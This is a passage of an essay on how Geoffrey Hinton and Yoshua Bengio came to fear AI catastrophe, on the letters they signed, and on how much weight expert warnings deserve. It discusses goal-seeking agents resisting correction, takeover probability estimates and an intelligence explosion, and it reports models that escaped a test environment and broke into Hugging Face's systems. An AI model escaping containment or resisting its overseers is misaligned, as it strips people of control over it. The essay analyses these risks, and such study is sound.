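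Bengio described his earlier views in an August 2023 blog essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had worked on the principles of intelligence since 1986, and for most of that time his results seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about misuse. In the 2010s he took up the social effects of AI and helped produce the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on the control problem, and understood the argument "intellectually", but it did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course.

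Many colleagues shared Bengio's reasons at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. Machines that reached that level would probably work differently from current ones, so it seemed hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and content to leave it to them. In another post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade.

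Bengio wrote these recollections after he had changed his mind, and people who change their minds may remember their earlier views as simpler than they were. But the 2015 letter and Hinton's remarks to Khatchadourian date from the earlier period and are consistent with Bengio's account. Both men knew the argument, did not reject it outright, and thought it concerned a distant future.

### Hinton and the advantage of identical copies

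Hinton's change of mind grew out of an attempt to save electricity. During his last few years at Google he worked on "mortal computing", hardware that would learn more like a brain. An ordinary digital network stores the strength of each connection, called its weight, as a number that another computer can read. Hinton wanted chips that would learn by varying their own electrical conductance, so that the weights would be part of the hardware. He told Rothman that such a machine might run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt. But nobody could copy what it had learned, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed.

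A mortal machine would therefore have to teach its successor. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hinton (2023) explained that a younger computer would have to mimic the outputs of an older one, which is "a slow and painful process". He had helped develop a good method for this, called distillation, in which one network gives another the probabilities of several plausible answers as well as the right one. He compared this to an art teacher telling a student that a painting is a Titian but looks in some ways like a Raphael. Distillation is still much slower than copying.

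Copies of a digital network can share what they learn directly, without teaching. Suppose two copies of a model start with a certain connection at strength 0.50. Training on chemistry papers would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.02 in the other. Averaging the two changes gives an increase of 0.01, so both copies set the connection to 0.51. Doing the same for every connection lets each copy gain something from material that only the other was trained on. Hinton gave the example of ten thousand networks learning ten thousand different things and then sharing them. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would mean nothing in another's.

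Hinton said that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures, so one exchange is equivalent to about 10 billion sentences. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 810 years to pass on a trillion bits.

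The number of bits is only a rough measure of knowledge, since much of the trillion bits may be redundant and a short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can change what the listener does next. But the gap is so wide that Hinton's point would hold even if the figures were off by a factor of a million. A more important limit is that the copies must be identical and still learning. Companies use this method during training, when many processors work through different data at once. Developers generally fix a chatbot's weights before releasing it, so it does not automatically learn from its conversations.

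Hinton also told the broadcaster Scott Pelley, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knew far more than any person did. This suggested to him that it had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The comparison is weaker evidence, because a chatbot has also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and might know more even if it learned less from each page. LeCun pointed out to Rothman that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, which no AI system came close to doing. Hinton's figures support the claim that digital systems can pool what they learn much better than people can, but they do not show that a single system learns better from the same experience.

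Hinton used the same reasoning as Omohundro to argue that powerful learning systems could be dangerous, since control helps with almost any goal. He told Rothman that nobody knew how to prevent a system from wanting control. In May 2023 he also said that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones (The Decoder, 2023). He had told Khatchadourian nearly the same thing in 2015, but he had since changed his mind about the timing. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so.

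Hinton's experience with chatbots contributed to his change of mind. He once replied to an interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The answer astonished him. Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the news came out on 1 May.

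### Bengio, ChatGPT and goal-directed systems

Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found some, and took them as a sign that the system was still far from deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2", a term from psychology. Over the next month or two, its command of language impressed him more and more. A TIME profile describes a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, which makes the change sound quicker than it does in his own essay. But the profile also says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

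GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, troubled Bengio more because it reasoned visibly better, although OpenAI had probably made no fundamental change beyond using more computing power, training and data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. He had previously estimated that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. This was a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and a researcher may be a poor judge of how close his unfinished method is to working. But his conclusion required only that he think human-level AI was possible within a few years.

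Bengio took the next step in his reasoning from Hinton's talk "Two Paths to Intelligence", given in Cambridge on 25 May 2023 (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). He inferred that a machine working on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because digital hardware calculates exactly and shares knowledge so fast. Machines would therefore not stay at roughly human level for long.

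ChatGPT answers questions and does not pursue projects of its own, so Bengio still had to explain how anyone could lose control of something like it. He argued that people could easily turn such a system into an agent. AutoGPT, a program that appeared in the spring of 2023, did this by giving a language model a goal, asking it for a list of steps, carrying out a step on the internet, and feeding the result back to the model to choose the next one. AutoGPT was clumsy, but an agent's quality depends mainly on its model, so each better model would give everyone a better agent. The old reasons why a goal-seeking system might resist correction would then apply to a technology that already existed. Bengio began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

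In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio argued that an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything, even if it could act in the physical world only through people it manipulated or paid. He also argued that a small probability of a very large harm deserves serious attention. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. Bengio rejected the comparison, along with other objections, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). The criticism is fair only if the probability is tiny, so the strength of his case depends a good deal on his shorter timeline, which is its least well-supported part.

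### Bengio on why researchers resist the conclusion

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying this, and wrote the August essay partly to explain what he did mean. He had built his career and identity on the idea of doing something useful for society, so if his research was dangerous, he had to question his own worth as well as his forecasts. He thought people in this position tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments, and he admitted that he had been "somehow looking the other way" himself. He also wrote that he could not ignore his feelings for his 20-month-old grandchild.

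This may well explain why somebody who had read Russell in 2019 took until 2023 to act on his arguments, but it is not evidence that Russell was right. The same psychology could also work the other way, since a researcher who fears he has harmed the world may exaggerate the harm, and one who warns of catastrophe gets a lot of attention. Bengio accepted that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he told people on both sides, himself included, to examine their motives.

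He had a better explanation for at least some of the disagreement, which he took from the researcher Allan Dafoe. Caution means different things in science and in making decisions. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which he put at 10 percent, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Two AI researchers could agree on a 10 percent chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to warn the public.

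### Other routes

Eric Horvitz co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, which wanted to reassure the public about the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 he helped write a paper that urged heads of government to prepare for one. By then he was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and he had tested an early version of GPT-4 as a co-author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which argued that the model showed the first signs of general intelligence. He may not have reversed his view entirely, since the panel seems to have considered the question open and the 2026 paper presents an explosion only as a possibility.

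Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the 2000 Turing Award, had not built his reputation on deep learning. He became one of the conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Yao, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others agreed on several "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The agreement did not bind any government or explain how each scientist had come to be worried, but it showed that scientists in both China and the West shared the concern.

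Dawn Song came to the subject from computer security, where researchers routinely ask how a system might fail under attack. By 2026 she was a vice president for AI research at Meta. The Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026) quotes her as saying that monitoring the work of AI agents now takes another AI because human abilities are no longer enough. Her worry starts from a practical problem with present systems and does not depend on a theory about the goals all intelligent machines would have.

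### Argument, observed capability and the influence of peers

The publication of good arguments does not explain when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. Wiener's article appeared in 1960, Russell's account of objectives in 2014 and *Human Compatible* in 2019. Some researchers changed their minds in those years, but Hinton and Bengio did not, although Hinton already agreed about control and Bengio had read Russell's book before it came out. Hinton's comparison of digital and biological learning was new in early 2023 and mattered to both men. But computers had been able to copy a network's weights for as long as he had worked on neural networks, so the comparison alone cannot explain why it struck him then.

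The dates fit the explanation that the systems themselves changed people's minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Hinton and Bengio both went public with their concerns within six months of ChatGPT's release. If this explanation is right, the people most surprised by the advance should also have moved furthest, and Bengio, who had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, cut his estimate drastically. But the systems' capability does not explain why only some researchers changed their minds. LeCun and thousands of others saw the same chatbots and did not become alarmed. A person also needed to believe that a very capable machine would be hard to control, and the arguments of the previous decade were essential to that belief.

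The evidence that peer influence changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds is mixed. They are old collaborators and changed their views at nearly the same time, as might be expected if one had influenced the other. On 3 May 2023 Hinton gave a forecast of 5 to 20 years for machines smarter than people, "without much confidence", and in August Bengio gave the same range for human-level AI with much more confidence. But Bengio had signed a public letter in March, before Hinton's resignation was known, so Hinton's announcement cannot have prompted Bengio's first public step, though they may have talked privately. LeCun was just as close to both men and did not change his mind.

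Younger colleagues also had an influence. Krueger, who had gone to Montreal to study under Bengio, was among the people Bengio thanked for help with his August essay. Hinton's most recent remarks are clearer evidence of peer influence. In November 2026 he said that he had been frightening people by telling them that AI might surpass them within 10 years, until he went to lectures by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, who spoke of the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying," Hinton added, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). His words show only that he took the shorter forecast seriously enough to be frightened by it and to pass it on, although a social media post that the site reproduces claims that Christiano "convinced him".

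Christiano's forecast is a personal estimate. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, whereas in September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported. The two figures don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions, but a listener could easily remember only the larger one.

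Hinton and Bengio most likely already accepted the arguments that a much more capable machine might be uncontrollable, and then came to believe, because of the chatbots, that such a machine might arrive in their lifetimes or their grandchildren's. Peers probably affected when they spoke and how they put it. The evidence comes largely from the two men's memories, and Hinton's timing has an additional explanation. He was 75 and could afford to leave Google, which freed him to speak, so he may have become afraid before he resigned.

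### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2015 letter had asked only for research. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, which cited "profound risks to society and humanity" (Document Journal, *Geoffrey Hinton has left Google, joining the chorus of industry leaders*, 2023). Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, then published their own letter about the risks of AI.

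Hinton refused to sign the pause letter. He told Rothman that China would not stop for six months, and that he did not know what people should do instead. With climate change, he said, one could at least see what a solution would look like.

A much shorter statement, which Krueger says he initiated, came out on 30 May 2023. It read in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, a newsletter that reproduces the text, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories. The language was far stronger than in 2015, but the statement called for no specific action. This is probably why Hinton could sign it after refusing to support the pause, and why the heads of companies racing to build more powerful systems could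 as well.

A year later, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors made detailed demands in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They also wanted governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt their development if necessary.

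That October Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, another neural network pioneer, who had signed the pause letter. Hinton warned in his banquet speech in Stockholm that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. He has since said that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to make full use of it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale", Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* interview. The prize gave journalists and governments who might have ignored a retired professor a simple reason to listen to him, though it honoured his work on machine learning and is no evidence that he can forecast the technology's effects.

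In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, along with politicians and celebrities who agreed on little else. Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition would have no fixed end date. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice the two might be hard to tell apart, because the signatories did not say how much consensus would be enough or who would measure it.

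On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and 19 co-authors returned to Good's 1965 idea in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They define the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced systems. AI systems that could do the same work would add the equivalent of millions more, because developers can copy them and run the copies in parallel. These systems could then help build better successors. Good could not point to any such machine. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

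The figure comes from a company measuring its own work, and a rise to 26 percent does not show that the rest will follow. In an Axios report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first writes that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but later notes that the authors consider it far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, long training runs or diminishing returns could all prevent it. Good's original argument did not account for diminishing returns, and his successors have acknowledged this gap but have not closed it.

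The list of authors matters as much as the argument. Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz and Song wrote it with Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz took part in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). LeCun was not an author, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*. The group asked governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to make the companies report how much of their research they had automated. It also suggested a limit on how fast capabilities grow, isolated networks for research, an option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow progress if needed.

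These demands are more detailed than those of 2025 but less absolute. They would allow the work to continue under supervision, and most of the restrictions are measures for governments to have ready. Laboratory employees could hardly have signed a call to prohibit their employers' main project. The demands therefore depended partly on who signed, and did not simply become harsher with each statement.

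Bengio now wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, according to the CBS News interview *We're racing towards huge dangers*. He also said in the interview that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

Unlike the earlier statements, a letter published in October 2026 responded to something that had already happened. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make such breaches public (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They also wanted models capable of hacking to be offline by default (Kervin 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls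 after AI containment failures*).

Hinton warned the leaders of the European Union about AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, as one of two outside guests at their first summit discussion devoted to the subject. In 2023 he had told Rothman that he did not know what to do. He now thinks developers should have to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do with a new medicine, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), a Turkish news report.

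## The case that senior scientists were right to speak out

A scientist can be right to warn of a danger that turns out not to exist, just as a doctor can be right to order a test that comes back clear. Most of the reasons Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Krueger give for speaking out concern who ought to speak and who is able to, and these reasons would hold even if the danger were fairly unlikely. What an outsider should conclude from famous scientists' worry is a separate and harder question.

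### The duty to warn

Bengio said he had a duty to speak out about AI long before he feared it could cause extinction. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) quotes him as saying that society had given him a voice because he was a pioneer of AI, and that using it was "my duty". He was referring to justice and other social effects of AI. An article on the Montreal Declaration at Robohub makes a similar argument about jobs, saying that computer scientists can contribute to the political debate "precisely because of our expertise". By April 2025 Bengio had extended this duty to catastrophic risks. He told a TED audience that he was unsure about being called a godfather of AI, but did "feel a responsibility" to talk about the risks (Bengio (2025), in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*).

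The duty to speak out could come from having helped to cause a danger or from knowing about it. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". If that is true, he is less to blame for the danger, but he still knows about it, and a plumber who smells gas in a customer's kitchen should say so regardless of who fitted the pipe.

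In his August 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, and that certainty of doom and ridicule are equally incompatible with an open mind. He was not persuaded by critics who call the risk speculative, because humanity has no earlier extinctions from which to draw statistics. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that people therefore have "no choice but to speculate", and that he could not simulate future research and human behaviour the way climate scientists simulate the climate.

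By this standard, scientists are justified in saying that a catastrophe is possible and that nobody knows how to prevent it. They have less support for predicting when it might happen or judging whether the problem can be solved. Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody intervened, and that no amount of investment was likely to produce, in the foreseeable future, tests that could show such a system to be safe. Yet in January 2026 Bengio said that his own new research had made him more optimistic by "a big margin" (Sharon Goldman, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Fortune, 2026). Both men think the public needs a warning, but they give very different impressions of how hopeless the situation is.

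### Who can speak and who listens

Hinton's years at Google are the usual example of why the warning had to come from outside AI companies. He said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Fortune). He denied that he had left to criticise the company (PC Gamer).

Google does not seem to have silenced Hinton. In 2018 more than 4,000 of its employees signed a public letter against the company's work for the American military, so employees could evidently protest, at least in large numbers. Hinton also objected, but privately, to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). Bengio told the newspaper that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out, but was too loyal to do it. Still, listeners cannot tell how much an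 employee has left out of a warning for his employer's sake. They have less reason to wonder about a professor with tenure and no company salary. Bengio had stayed at his university when colleagues left for Google and Meta, so he did not have to resign before he spoke.

Students and junior researchers lack the job security and audience of a tenured professor. Krueger, who remembers extinction as a taboo subject, was already very concerned about it when he wrote his master's thesis under Bengio. Bengio admitted to Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention". When Bengio raised the same concern in 2023, the United States Senate invited him to testify. This supports the claim that a senior voice was needed, but it also reflects poorly on the profession, which could have heard the argument from a student years earlier.

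The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerned extinction, to make such worries easier to raise. It explained in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement could create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and also knows that the others know it. Imagine twenty researchers in a department who are all privately worried, each of whom thinks she is the only one. Nobody speaks, and the silence strengthens each researcher's belief that she is alone. If Hinton wrote to all twenty in confidence, each would learn that he was worried but nothing about her colleagues. If he puts his name at the top of a public list, all twenty can see it and can assume that the others have too, so mentioning the subject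 at lunch becomes much less risky.

Bengio thinks that something like this happened. Many people had been worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged", he said in University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). He guessed to Lovely, laughing, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention had gone from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent, but this was an impression, not a survey result. Famous signatories could also replace one pressure to conform with another, so that students now hide their doubts about the danger. Eminent doubters could still speak openly. A week after the statement came out, Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, under the headline "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!", that scientists he "really" respected had signed it (*Existential Risk?*). It is harder to know how free doctoral students felt to say the same.

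Governments also pay attention to credentials. In *Human Compatible*, Russell reused the alien civilisation from his 2014 article with Hawking, but this time the aliens email their warning and get an out-of-office reply from humanity. He told TIME that recent advances and the concern of leading scientists had "made governments receptive", and that with the pause letter of March 2023 "humanity returned to the office". Bengio's appointments fit this account. He joined the United Nations' scientific advisory board, and the British government asked him to chair an international report on the risks of advanced AI. He also announced on social media that he had co-written the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice.

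A seat on a committee does not by itself change what companies do. Bengio told his TED audience that no computer scientist is cited more often than he is, but that people still dismiss his warnings. He also said that "nobody paused" after the pause letter. In February 2026 Russell accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, according to Fortune (2026).

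The professors were only part of the reason people started listening. The *New York Times* attributed the extinction statement to "industry leaders" in its headline (Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Bengio himself wrote that these once-marginal questions captured public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*).

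### The physicists of Pugwash and the biologists of 1975

Scientists who warn about AI often compare themselves to the physicists who turned against nuclear weapons. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, most of them Nobel laureates, published a manifesto warning that a nuclear war might end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. The first was held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, had left the atomic bomb project before it was finished. Like Hinton, he used the authority he had gained by building a technology to argue for restraining it.

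The comparison with the nuclear physicists is weakest on evidence. "We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima," Bengio told University Affairs. By 1955 people had seen what nuclear weapons did to a city. The physicists had to explain how much worse a war with hydrogen bombs would be, whereas Hinton and Bengio have to persuade people that a machine beyond human control is possible. Nuclear weapons also belonged to a handful of governments, which could sign treaties about them. Private companies lead AI development and sell AI for many useful purposes. Pugwash is probably a better model for the meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists than for public letters.

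The biologists of 1975 are closer to the AI case because they acted before anyone had been hurt. After a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, they agreed at Asilomar to resume most of them, with stricter containment for those judged more hazardous. Bengio had this kind of restraint in mind when he told Lovely that in biology "you're not allowed to do anything you want". But the biologists could stop the work because many of them ran the laboratories that did it, while most of the professors who signed the pause letter had no control over the training runs they wanted to stop.

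The outcome in biology is also awkward for both sides of the AI dispute. The disasters that the biologists feared did not happen, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. Sceptics can call this a false alarm, but it did fairly little harm, since researchers lost some time and then carried on. That helps the case for modest and reversible precautions on AI. It helps the case for an indefinite prohibition much less, because that would mean giving up a great deal if the danger were imaginary.

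### What an expert's warning is worth as evidence

Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments may still learn something from who believes them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. None of these is decisive, and Goldman was especially suspicious of relying only on the number of experts who agree.

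This example uses invented numbers to show why. An outsider initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She believes an expert would be 60 percent likely to issue a public warning if the danger were real and 20 percent likely if it were not. A warning is therefore three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one should triple her odds to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent.

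| What the outsider hears (invented numbers) | Odds that the danger is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One expert warns | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| A second, independent expert also warns | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| The second expert merely follows the first | 3 to 19 | 14% |

In the last case, the second expert would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not the danger was real, so the outsider learns nothing new from his agreement. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and compared their agreement to a rumour, which becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

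Bengio's view is only partly independent of Russell's and Hinton's. Russell's book and Hinton's Cambridge talk both shaped it, but he did not act on the book until he had seen what the chatbots could do, whereas a disciple would not have waited. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that an opinion that depends on someone else's is always worthless. One reason might be that some followers are good at choosing whom to follow, and a researcher of Bengio's ability is better placed than most people to notice a bad argument about neural networks. His warning should probably multiply the outsider's odds by more than one but less than three.

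In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives, and values both. Hinton and Bengio fit the first description better than the second, since they spent decades on the same methods and shared a prize for them. Russell, who worked on reasoning and probability, and Dawn Song, who came from computer security, add more variety than another deep learning pioneer would.

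A warning is also stronger evidence if the speaker has to sacrifice something to give it. Having to give up a good job or disown one's life's work might, for example, cut the chance of a warning from 60 to 30 percent if the danger is real, and from 20 to 5 percent if it is not, because people with weak reasons are more easily put off. A warning would then be six times as likely if the danger is real, and a single one would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that it is real from 5 to 24 percent. Bengio told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. Hinton gave up his post at Google, though this was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger man. The motives of the company heads who signed the extinction statement are less clear, because saying that your product might end the world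 also advertises its power.

### Whether they are experts on the right subject

All this assumes that the expert knows the subject. Hinton and Bengio won their prizes for showing how to train neural networks. Whether AI will escape human control depends partly on how it is trained, but also on how companies compete, what governments permit and how people react. Neither man has special training in these other areas. Bengio has written that he is "not an ethics expert". He also accepts that AI researchers, who are used to running experiments, have to reason about this subject more as social scientists do.

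The prizes are weaker evidence than their prestige suggests. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among established experts that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A Turing Award jury has therefore certified Hinton's work on neural networks but not his forecasts. His record as a forecaster is not impressive. After leaving Google, he told an audience that this stage of AI "was not foreseeable", and Bengio called the chatbots' mastery of language "completely unexpected". Russell also told The Irish Times that whenever Hinton had a new idea, he would end his talk by announcing that this was how the brain worked. The joke is affectionate, but its point is serious for anyone who relies on Hinton's comparison between brains and machines.

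The best reply is that the warning requires less expertise than a forecast. Bengio's central claim is that nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI agent controllable. This describes the state of research in his own field, which he is as qualified as anyone to judge. Goldman would call it a secondary question, meaning one about what evidence and arguments exist. The claim is also easy to challenge, because a colleague who had a method could publish it. Bengio's opinion on how soon such agents will arrive, and whether governments will cope, deserves more weight than a stranger's but much less than his opinion on neural networks.

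### Selective reporting and eminent dissenters

Outsiders mostly hear from the experts whom journalists choose to quote, and alarm makes a better story than calm. In October 2025, Fortune published *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025)). Bengio gave the magazine an optimistic interview in January 2026, but in May it put the October headline on a page with a new date (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)). This is only one example, and Fortune did report his optimism.

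If a reporter quoted only the experts who warn, a reported warning would lose most of its value as evidence. With ten independent experts who have the same invented tendencies as before, the chance that at least one will warn is about 89 percent if there is no danger and almost 100 percent if the danger is real. The news that "an expert has warned" is then only 1.12 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the outsider's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 percent to less than 6.

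One way round this is to choose the experts before knowing what they think. The 2018 Turing Award went to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for deep learning, years before any of them signed a statement about extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement and LeCun did not. In the illustration, an expert stays silent with a probability of 40 percent if the danger is real and 80 percent if it is not, so one expert's silence should halve the outsider's odds that the danger is real. Two independent warnings and one silence would put her estimate of the probability at about 19 percent. If Bengio had merely followed Hinton, it would be about 7 percent.

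Both figures are above the 5 percent she started with and well below the 32 percent she would reach by listening only to the two who warned. Different starting numbers would change them considerably, and nobody can measure the right ones, because there are no past cases of machines more capable than people. LeCun has also spoken up. Bengio recalls many debates with him, and an outsider who watches them can see who answers the other's points and who avoids them. Goldman thought answering them was a fair but fallible sign of greater expertise, as long as the outsider does not mistake polish for knowledge.

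## The case that the danger is remote or unproven

Some sceptical computer scientists think that machines able to escape human control are a long way off. Others think that nobody has given a good reason to expect such machines to escape, however soon they arrive, and many hold both views. New evidence about what AI systems can do is mainly relevant to the first view. For example, AI systems can now write useful software, which proves wrong anyone who said in 2015 that this was at least fifty years away, but does not show that such a system would have a reason to resist its owner.

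### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument that the danger is far off came from Andrew Ng in March 2015, two months after the San Juan conference. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overcrowding on Mars is about ignorance as well as distance. Someone who tried to relieve that crowding today would know nothing about the settlement's size, food supply or laws, so most of their work would be useless to the people who eventually needed it. In 2015, Ng could fairly say the same about work on the risks of a machine that nobody knew how to build.

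Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Companies were spending heavily to build human-level AI, whereas nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. He also asked whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. The asteroid is a weaker comparison, because astronomers can calculate its orbit but nobody can calculate when human-level AI will arrive. Bengio argued in 2024 that this uncertainty is a reason to start early, since laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a hostile survey of the sceptics' arguments by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, similarly argues that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines that need them.

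By June 2023 Ng had a different objection. In *Existential Risk?* he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction at all, not that extinction was far away. He accepted other risks, including bias, job losses and concentration of power, and felt an "ethical responsibility" to keep an open mind about extinction. He then talked with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should work towards a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had.

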